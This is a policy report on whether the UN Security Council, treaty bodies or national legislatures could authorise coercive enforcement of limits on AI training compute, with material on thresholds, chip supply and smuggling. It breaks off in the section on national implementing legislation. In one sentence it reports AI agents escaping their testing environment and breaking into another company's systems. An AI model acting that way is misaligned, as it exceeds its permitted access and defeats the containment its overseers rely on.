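# Who can authorise enforcement of international limits on AI training compute, and how long that authority lasts

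## What enforcing a compute limit involves, and what legitimacy adds

Under an international limit on AI training compute, states would agree to ban, or require a licence for, any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. In training, developers build an AI model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. The most capable models have generally taken the most computing power to train. Researchers and campaign groups have published drafts of such a limit since 2023, mostly because they worry that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction.

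No government has adopted a compute limit. The United States and China talk about AI, but not about limiting compute. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two presidents want humans involved in major military decisions, and that neither side has explained how this will work. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion article published in The Indian Express in September 2026, argued that cooperation will probably stop short of limits on development because each government fears that restraining itself would give the other an advantage. If that is right, a limit would need some way to make unwilling companies and governments comply, and someone with the authority to order enforcement.

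### Training compute and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal points. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Regulatory proposals use both measures, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) explains. For example, they might limit a training run to 10²⁵ FLOP and a cluster to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

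There are two common ways to estimate the compute of a training run. The first multiplies the model's parameters (its internal numbers) by the units of text it was trained on, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion units of text, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts usually use as the unit for counting the world's stock, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s would take about 110 days to complete a run of Llama's size.

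A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule prohibits a run, requires a licence for it or triggers monitoring. The table below lists estimates of models' training compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, alongside official thresholds and some of the proposed prohibitions that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or threshold |
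|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues: prohibition |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110: reporting duty, since revoked |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* (both 2025): prohibition |

The proposed limits differ greatly in how much training they would prohibit. A prohibition at 10²⁷ would have allowed every model in the table, while the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, sets a ceiling of 10²⁴, less than a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The official thresholds are far milder than any of these proposals. A developer that passes 10²⁵ in the EU may still train the model, but must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.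 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report.

That gap matters because the figures are getting harder to know. The RAND Forecasting Initiative question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (September 2025) notes that developers often keep training compute proprietary. According to Epoch AI, the largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so larger undisclosed runs have probably happened since. Where a developer reveals too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. That error hardly matters for research on trends, but it would matter a great deal to an inspector who has to decide whether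 a run exceeded a limit.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Training compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a developer can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, reusing or expanding parts of one, or letting a smaller model compute for longer each time it answers. In that paper's example, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the developer uses enough compute to run the model repeatedly on the same task.

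### Why chips, and who has them

Regulators accept such a rough proxy because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists what makes chips easier to control: frontier training requires them, they sit in large buildings that use a lot of power, an authority can count them and refuse to supply them, and very few companies make them.

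Timing also matters, because an enforcer who acts after a training run has finished is probably too late. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The finished model is a file, around a terabyte for the largest open models, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

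A handful of firms produce advanced AI chips and the equipment and memory they require. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them, and that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. China's industry is small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

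Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71%. A limit that applied to everyone would therefore affect American companies first and most.

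These counts are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the global stock. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection gets much harder below that size, and they caution that the threshold rests on a single open-source analysis.

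How much this matters depends on where the limit is set. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only three days to reach 10²⁴. A site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in a month. A strict cap therefore requires the enforcer to inspect many more buildings, including much more ordinary ones.

### The ladder of coercion

Coercive enforcement means making an actor comply against its will. For a compute limit the available measures, from mildest to most severe, look roughly like this:

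1. Refusing a licence. Developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies check for approval before they rent out the machines. Fines back up the refusal.
2. Withholding hardware. Supplier states block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cap production, or cut off cloud access for outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining the scheme.
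3. Inspecting sites, with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and challenge inspections (visits on demand to places that have aroused suspicion).
4. Switching off. Operators power down the chips while inspectors watch, or shut a whole facility.
5. Imposing sanctions on companies or states that refuse any of the above.
6. Seizing chips, or disabling them by sabotage or cyberattack.
7. Using military force against data centres or the power supply they depend on.

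Licensing, inspection and shutdown work through the government of the country where the chips are located. Withholding hardware requires the cooperation of the states in the supply chain, but not of that government. Sanctions, seizure and force are for cases where the host government refuses to cooperate, and these cases raise the hardest questions about authority.

The technical literature covers responses to violations in less detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred policies, but their own analysis stops once a violation is detected. They leave open how to respond and who would run the regime. Barnett goes further and accepts that extreme cases might call for military force. He expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would also be worried enough to enforce the limits against others. He may be right, but the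 leader who signs an agreement may well not be the one who has to enforce it.

### Authority, belief and justification

Legal authority is the power to act under the rules of a legal system, whether or not anyone approves. Legitimacy, as social scientists mostly use the word, is the belief among the people affected that a body has the right to rule on the matter. Normative legitimacy concerns whether that belief is justified. An action can have one of these without the others. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without authorisation from the UN Security Council, and the Independent International Commission on Kosovo concluded in 2000 that the campaign was illegal but legitimate.

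For the normative question, the most useful standard comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They wanted a bar below full justice, because people who disagree about justice still have to decide together which institutions to support. Their standard has these conditions:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights.
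- Comparative benefit: it provides goods that states could not obtain without it, and no feasible alternative would do clearly better.
- Institutional integrity: there is no gross and lasting gap between its conduct and the procedures and goals it professes.

Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether an institution meets these conditions, or will disagree about it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to publish reliable information that outside critics can use to test its claims, and to let those critics contest the terms on which it is held accountable. Democratic states must also continue to consent to the institution.

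A compute limit could struggle to meet nearly all of these conditions. If inspectors could freely enter foreign data centres while American military or laboratory sites stayed exempt, the gap between the regime's professed and actual conduct would be obvious, given how many of the chips are in the United States. Comparative benefit depends on the cap preventing dangerous training, which smuggling and the workarounds above put in doubt. Accountability conflicts with secrecy, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. On Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning about democratic consent, the consent of a government that does not answer to its people carries little normative weight, yet China's cooperation would be worth more to the regime than that of almost any democracy.

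In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when decisions reflect what the governed want, and output legitimacy comes from results, when decisions effectively serve the common good. International bodies, which voters barely know, tend to rely on results. That would be difficult for a body enforcing a compute limit, because success would mean that a catastrophe did not happen, and sceptics could always reply that none was coming. The losses, such as cancelled data centres and products that never arrive, would be visible at once. This suggests that participation deserves more weight here than in aviation safety, where accident rates show whether the rules work.

 

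In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, argue for participation. They argue that writing on AI governance concentrates on good and bad outcomes and neglects procedure. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks it. This standard is hard to meet at the global level, and most arms control treaties would probably fail it too. But the difficulty they raise is real, because a compute limit would apply to a few dozen organisations, while everyone has a stake in the risks and benefits of what those organisations build.

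### What legitimacy does for an enforcer

Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), distinguished three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. An enforcer who relies on fear alone has to watch everyone, and nobody can watch every small data centre. Satellites work without permission, but aerial surveillance needs access to airspace, power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities, and whistleblowing needs employees who think it is right to report their employer. The more that people accept the limit, the more of these sources the enforcer can use, and the less often it has to resort to sanctions or force.

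Acceptance also brings help from other states, which matters when the factories, machines and memory come from several countries. It also makes a measure more likely to survive a change of government. President Biden created the American reporting threshold by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Revoking it was easy both because it was an executive order and because the incoming administration did not support it.

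Even so, legitimacy cannot replace power. American export controls have held down China's share of compute without Beijing's approval. But by Epoch AI's median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled past the controls, although the profits would tempt smugglers under a widely accepted regime too.

The belief that counts is not a single belief, because at least four audiences hold it, and each can withhold something different:

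- The target state can refuse inspectors, hide chips or retaliate.
- Third states can decline to apply sanctions or let chips pass through. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China via Malaysia.
- The enforcer's own public pays for the limit, and can vote out the government that imposed it.
- The firms and researchers under restriction can lobby, conceal their work or move abroad. They are also the people most likely to know about a violation.

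A measure that reassures one audience may alienate another. Exempting American laboratories would please American firms but confirm the Chinese government's suspicions, while intrusive inspections in the United States would ease those suspicions but displease the firms.

There are three main positions on who could authorise coercion in these conditions. The first is that only the Security Council, or a treaty body that states have agreed to obey, can authorise coercion against a state. The second is that the authority lies with national legislatures, which answer to the voters who bear the burden and can bind the companies that own the chips. The third is that a coalition of powerful states may act in self-defence, without waiting for international or legislative approval, if it judges that a rival's training run threatens its survival.

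## The case for authority from the Security Council or a treaty body

One argument for leaving coercion to the UN Security Council is that no other institution can bind nearly every government with a single vote. All 193 members of the UN have accepted its Charter. Under Articles 24 and 25, they agree that the Council acts on their behalf in matters of peace and security, and they promise to carry out its decisions.

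A compute limit would need that reach because smugglers have already moved chips into China through Malaysia, and chips can get past an export ban wherever a transit country ignores it. A Council decision would bind the transit country too. It would also spread the cost of lost sales, since each supplier has less to fear from competitors bound by the same ban.

The voting rule offers some protection against self-interested enforcement. The Council has fifteen members, and a decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France). Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so if Washington alone enforced a cap on training, many governments would suspect it of protecting that lead. A measure designed to favour one country's AI industry would have trouble passing the Council. The rule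 also guards against mistakes. Evidence that a foreign data centre has broken a compute limit will often be ambiguous, and a government that has to persuade others must show them its evidence. The United States and Britain tried to persuade the Council in 2003 and could not get the votes to authorise invading Iraq.

### What Council approval adds

Governments have often used force without the Council's approval, yet many of the same governments work to get it when they can. To explain this, the political scientist Erik Voeten described the Council as an elite pact, an understanding among powerful states about the limits of acceptable force, in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). While the strongest state stays within those limits, other states can be fairly confident that it is not exploiting them, and they cooperate. If it oversteps,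 they have a shared signal to resist. Voeten doubted that governments seek approval because of the Council's legal consistency, its debates or the fairness of its procedures, all of which have considerable shortcomings. On his account, a Council vote reassures governments and voters about the consequences of an intervention, whatever they think of the Council itself.

Alexander Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), gave more weight to information. A powerful state that goes through the Council loses time, exposes its plans to scrutiny and may have to settle for a narrower mandate than it wanted. A state with sweeping aims would be reluctant to accept these drawbacks, so foreign leaders can infer that a state willing to accept them has limited aims. Foreign publics, who know little about the dispute, learn that governments with differing interests looked at the plan and let it pass.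 Thompson's main case was the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the United States obtained a mandate to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped soon after it had done so.

For a compute limit, both theories suggest asking the Council for a narrow mandate, such as one to shut down a single named facility, with inspectors to confirm the shutdown. Such a mandate would hinder an enforcer that really wanted to cripple a rival's whole AI industry.

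Each theory also depends on a condition that AI makes harder to meet. Thompson's signal is informative only if the voting states are reasonably neutral, but two of the five veto holders are the main competitors in AI. Voeten's pact works among states strong enough to upset the order, and for compute those states are not the five permanent members. France, Britain and Russia have a small share of the world's AI chips, while Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea each control a part of the supply chain that nobody can easily replace.

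### From a threat to the peace to the use of force

The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter only after it determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has extended the term well beyond the threat of invasion to cover terrorism, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, in 2014, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A training run injures no one in itself, so the Council would have to base a finding on what the finished model might do. That would be a bold step, though a stock of weapons material injures no one in itself either. France has started to make the argument. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France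 told the Council in September 2026 that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biological and chemical matters easier to obtain. On that reasoning, AI falls within the Council's remit.

After such a finding, Article 41 allows the Council to order measures short of armed force. The article lists cutting economic relations, communications and diplomatic ties as examples, but the Council can order other measures too. In 1993 it created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the tribunal's judges later held that Article 41 gave it the power to do so. A ban on supplying chips to a state, or an order to freeze the assets of a company that had trained a model above the compute cap, would be much more conventional than creating a tribunal.

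Under Article 42, the Council may turn to force if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, so it need not try them first. The Charter provides for governments to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no government has ever concluded one. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". Very few militaries could strike a data centre in a well-defended country. The Council could decide whether they may act and on what terms, but it could not compel them to, and it offers much less assurance that states will share the burden than it does with sanctions. States with a mandate may also interpret it broadly, as several Council members complained after the intervention in Libya in 2011.

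### Resolution 1540 and the power to legislate

The Council has occasionally made rules as well as punished violations. In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through a network of private dealers. The main nuclear treaty placed duties on governments but none directly on dealers. On 28 April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to maintain controls on related materials, borders and exports.

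In a version for compute, the Council could find that uncontrolled frontier training threatens the peace, and require each state to prohibit runs above a threshold and control the export of advanced chips. Private companies do most frontier training, so a duty aimed at private actors would cover more of the AI problem than of the weapons problem. The rule would bind all UN members at once, without holdouts or years of ratification.

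But the sponsors of Resolution 1540 gave up little. The resolution dealt with non-state actors and left the permanent members' arsenals alone, and those five states worked on the draft among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members. A similar resolution on training compute would restrict American and Chinese companies more than any others.

Other states also objected to the procedure. India complained that the Council was taking on the power to legislate for all states. Pakistan's ambassador doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto was the right one to oversee non-proliferation, although Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the resolution. A treaty binds a state because its government agreed to it, often with its parliament's approval. By contrast, the Council instructed the parliaments of all 191 member states to pass laws, though only its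 fifteen members had a vote on the resolution.

The complaint would probably be stronger over AI. The Stimson Center has pointed out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to keep the technology from them, as they believe the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear technology. Dwan took part in negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation. She now sees more agreement that governments should discuss safety and risk, but calls this very new.

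Resolution 1540 also sets no automatic penalty for a government that ignores it. A Security Council committee collects reports and helps states draft laws, but the Council would have to vote again to impose a penalty.

### An inspectorate that reports to the Council

A treaty would answer the objection about consent, since only states that joined would be bound by it. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, published an argument for an AI institution modelled on the IAEA, starting from China's July 2025 proposal for an international AI body.

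IAEA inspectors report suspected violations to the Director General, who takes them to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. It can demand that the state remedy the violation and can cut off technical assistance. For harsher measures, it reports the case to the Security Council. In June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria over a destroyed building that the agency thought had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

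The arrangement still has advantages. An accused government has to respond to measurements, which are harder to dismiss than a rival's allegations. A technical agency can also work in places where the UN cannot easily go. China insists that Taiwan is not a state and keeps it out of the UN, yet the IAEA has inspected Taiwanese nuclear sites for decades under an arrangement with the United States. A compute regime would almost certainly need something similar, because Taiwanese factories make so many of the world's AI chips.

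People who draft AI treaties have thought less about punishment than about inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and judge the risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues see some benefit in having an international institution carry out inspections, but leave "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement with the member states.

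In practice, the US government would stop American developers and the Chinese government would stop Chinese ones. Foreign governments would often also have to trust the judgement behind a pause, because security rules may prevent an institute from examining another country's models in depth. Scholefield and colleagues consider both countries' participation essential, but their list of provisions includes no penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause.

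Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a stricter treaty in 2023. It would prohibit civilian and military AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would reach the lower threshold in about a month. Each state would enforce the ban on its own territory, declare its large concentrations of hardware, regularly test whether it could halt a training run in time, and report suspected violators to the Security Council. The parties would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to verify compliance and adjust the thresholds.

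Miotti and Wasil want this agency to ensure that members enforce the treaty, but they give it no specific power to punish. Their article on disputes refers only to negotiation and other peaceful means. The Security Council is therefore the only body in the draft that could coerce an unwilling state. A member could also withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. After that, a large data centre could exceed the cap within days.

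### The veto

Both routes end at the Council, where the two countries with the most compute can block any measure against themselves. Russia used its veto this way in February 2022, against a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI and a related provision on regional bodies. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes sanctions and authorises force.

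On Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, and each can veto any Chapter VII measure against itself. Permanent members also use their vetoes to protect allies, as the United States has often done for Israel. A Gulf state with data centres full of American chips might expect the same protection if Washington approved of what it was training. The Council could therefore coerce mainly states with little frontier compute and no permanent member to protect them.

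Coercing those states would still be useful, because they include the most likely smuggling routes and refuges for developers who want to escape a limit. The Council can impose severe sanctions when its permanent members agree, as it did repeatedly and unanimously against North Korea between 2006 and 2017, until China and Russia vetoed a further round in 2022. If the United States and China first agreed on a compute limit, they could use the Council to extend it to everyone else. This is probably the Council's most realistic role, though its authority would then depend on a deal the two governments had made outside the Council.

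### Ways around the veto

Several international bodies can act against a violator without any state having a veto, but their powers are much weaker.

| Body | Votes needed | Veto | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 9 of 15 | Five states | Binding sanctions, force |
| General Assembly | Two-thirds of those voting, on peace and security | None | Recommending sanctions or, in some cases, force |
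| IAEA Board | Majority of those voting | None | Ending assistance, reporting to the Council |
| Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Two-thirds of those voting | None | Suspending rights, recommending sanctions |

In its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the General Assembly claimed the right to recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. In May 1951 it recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods for China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. It could also recommend an embargo on chips, which might encourage governments that already want to withhold them but fear acting alone. But the Assembly could not oblige other governments to join, and the Soviet Union went on supplying China after 1951. The 1950 resolution also allows the Assembly to recommend force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression,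 and a training run would be at most a threat to the peace.

A two-thirds majority would also be hard to win. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, in which every member has a vote, adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The resolution called for wider access to AI, warned against a few companies and countries monopolising it, and left out military uses, yet it won only 58% of the votes cast for or against. A proposal for sanctions on the United States or China would probably do worse.

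States could also agree in advance to give up the veto on this one subject. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control and insisted that no veto should protect violators. The Soviet Union refused, partly because countries friendly to the United States held a majority in the UN and would have decided what counted as a violation. China could raise the same objection to a compute treaty today. The United States might object in the same way to a body whose members mostly want easier access to American technology.

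Existing treaties suggest that states will give international bodies little power. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. No state could block the decision, but the Syrian government lost very little by it.

A treaty body would have more leverage if it controlled access to something that states need. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which an international organisation would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the restrictions covered chips, most countries would have to join. The United States would probably be an exception. It relies on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory, but Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea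 depend on American military support and seem unlikely to cut off the United States because a treaty body had voted for it.

### The Council's session of September 2026

The Council first discussed AI in 2023. At a debate in September 2025, its members disagreed about whether governance should be central or national, as CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In mid-September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, by the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), argued that warnings from the companies' own leaders call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A week later, on 23 September, France convened what the Center on International Cooperation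 calls the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no country could contain the danger alone. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging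 Face asked for more disclosure and more open-source AI, and warned against making decisions out of fear.

According to Xinhua, none of the four asked for a limit on training compute or for penalties against states. Amodei's verification systems come closest to what a compute limit would need. They would show whether a state had kept its commitments, but would not settle how to respond if it had not.

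Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that the rapid progress of AI was no reason to pause it or constrain it with new global structures, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* adds that he told other governments to legislate for their own people, as American representatives would for theirs.

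China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for an early global framework with broad support, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, objected to exclusive clubs, and welcomed new members to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China has promoted. China's position is much more supportive of the UN than the American one, but supporting a framework does not commit China to accepting foreign inspectors or a cap on its training runs.

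Russia sided with neither. The Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) quotes Russia's deputy representative as saying that states should decide on controls nationally and that international dialogue should rest on consensus. Two of the five veto holders therefore spoke against the kind of international control that a compute limit requires. A Chapter VII resolution on compute would be inconceivable without at least a change of policy in Washington.

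Elsewhere in the UN, the work on AI is advisory. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July 2026. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both, says governments can next review both mandates in 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, a former UN adviser on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and the governments that host them.

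In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted the framework in place by the following year, with credible independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue it.

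Some of those who want binding rules have started to propose using market access to enforce them. In a video message to the summit, President Macron of France proposed that companies be required to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed, before selling in the signatories' markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar case that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made in October. They want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. No veto could block these countries, and few AI companies could afford to lose so many customers. But a condition of sale applies only to products, so a developer could still train a model above the cap and keep it for its own use.

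## The case for authority from national legislatures

The legislature of the country where the chips are can make it a crime to train a model, whereas foreign customers can only refuse to buy it. A single act of Congress would bind the five American firms that own most of the world's AI compute. The government could enforce the act with its own police and courts and pay for inspectors from its own budget, while an international body has to rely on its members for most of this.

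Voters can also remove the legislators who pass such an act. A country that enforces a strict limit would lose jobs, tax revenue and products, and supporters of national authority think the people who bear those losses should be able to end the policy. Existing elections give them a way to do this, which is participation in Scharpf's sense.

### Who wants national authority

Supporters of authority from national legislatures agree on little else. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains and pause other advanced development. Sanders argued that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", in a press release the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.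 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who wants to halt the construction of data centres, said that "Congress has a moral obligation to stand with the American people", according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

President Trump also wants decisions about AI to stay in national hands, but he does not want a limit. He told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His science adviser told the Security Council that governments should legislate for their own people. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump also promised to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

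The policy analyst Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a national government can supervise the industry without first hiring a large new bureaucracy, because only a few firms build frontier AI. He sees shortcomings in international governance during the transition to advanced AI and proposes a national statute instead. Under it, developers could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return they would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

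However, Ball does not support a compute limit. He notes that some frontier reasoning models fell below thresholds set before those models existed, and he would rather regulate companies than models. His opt-in scheme also would not bind developers who stay out, so advocates of a compute limit could use his argument about national capacity but would need a different scheme.

Casar's bill would begin with a domestic pause and direct a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to seek international agreements alongside the State Department. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an agreement in place. Both sides have a point, because a government has little to offer in a negotiation unless it can stop its own developers, but it gives away its main concession if it stops them before reaching an agreement.

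### From treaty to search warrant

Even a limit set by treaty needs a national law before it can stop a company. This law, called implementing legislation, turns a duty between governments into one that officials can enforce against people and firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example because it provides for international inspections of private factories.

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The convention required the United States to prohibit chemical weapons on its territory but left the penalties to each member, so American prosecutors had no new crime to charge. Congress created one in October 1998 with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. Anyone who makes, holds or uses a chemical weapon can now go to prison for any term of years, or for life if someone dies.

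The same Act governs inspections. When inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons choose an American plant for a routine visit, US officials must first ask the owner's permission, which the owner can refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the officials ask a magistrate judge for an administrative warrant. They must show that the plant is of a type the convention covers and that the inspectors chose it by the proper procedure, but they don't need to suspect a violation.

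Challenge inspections, which a member requests when it suspects another of a violation, are harder to authorise. If the site's owner refuses entry, US officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place and of what they expect to find. A company that wilfully keeps inspectors out after a judge has issued a warrant risks fines and prosecution.

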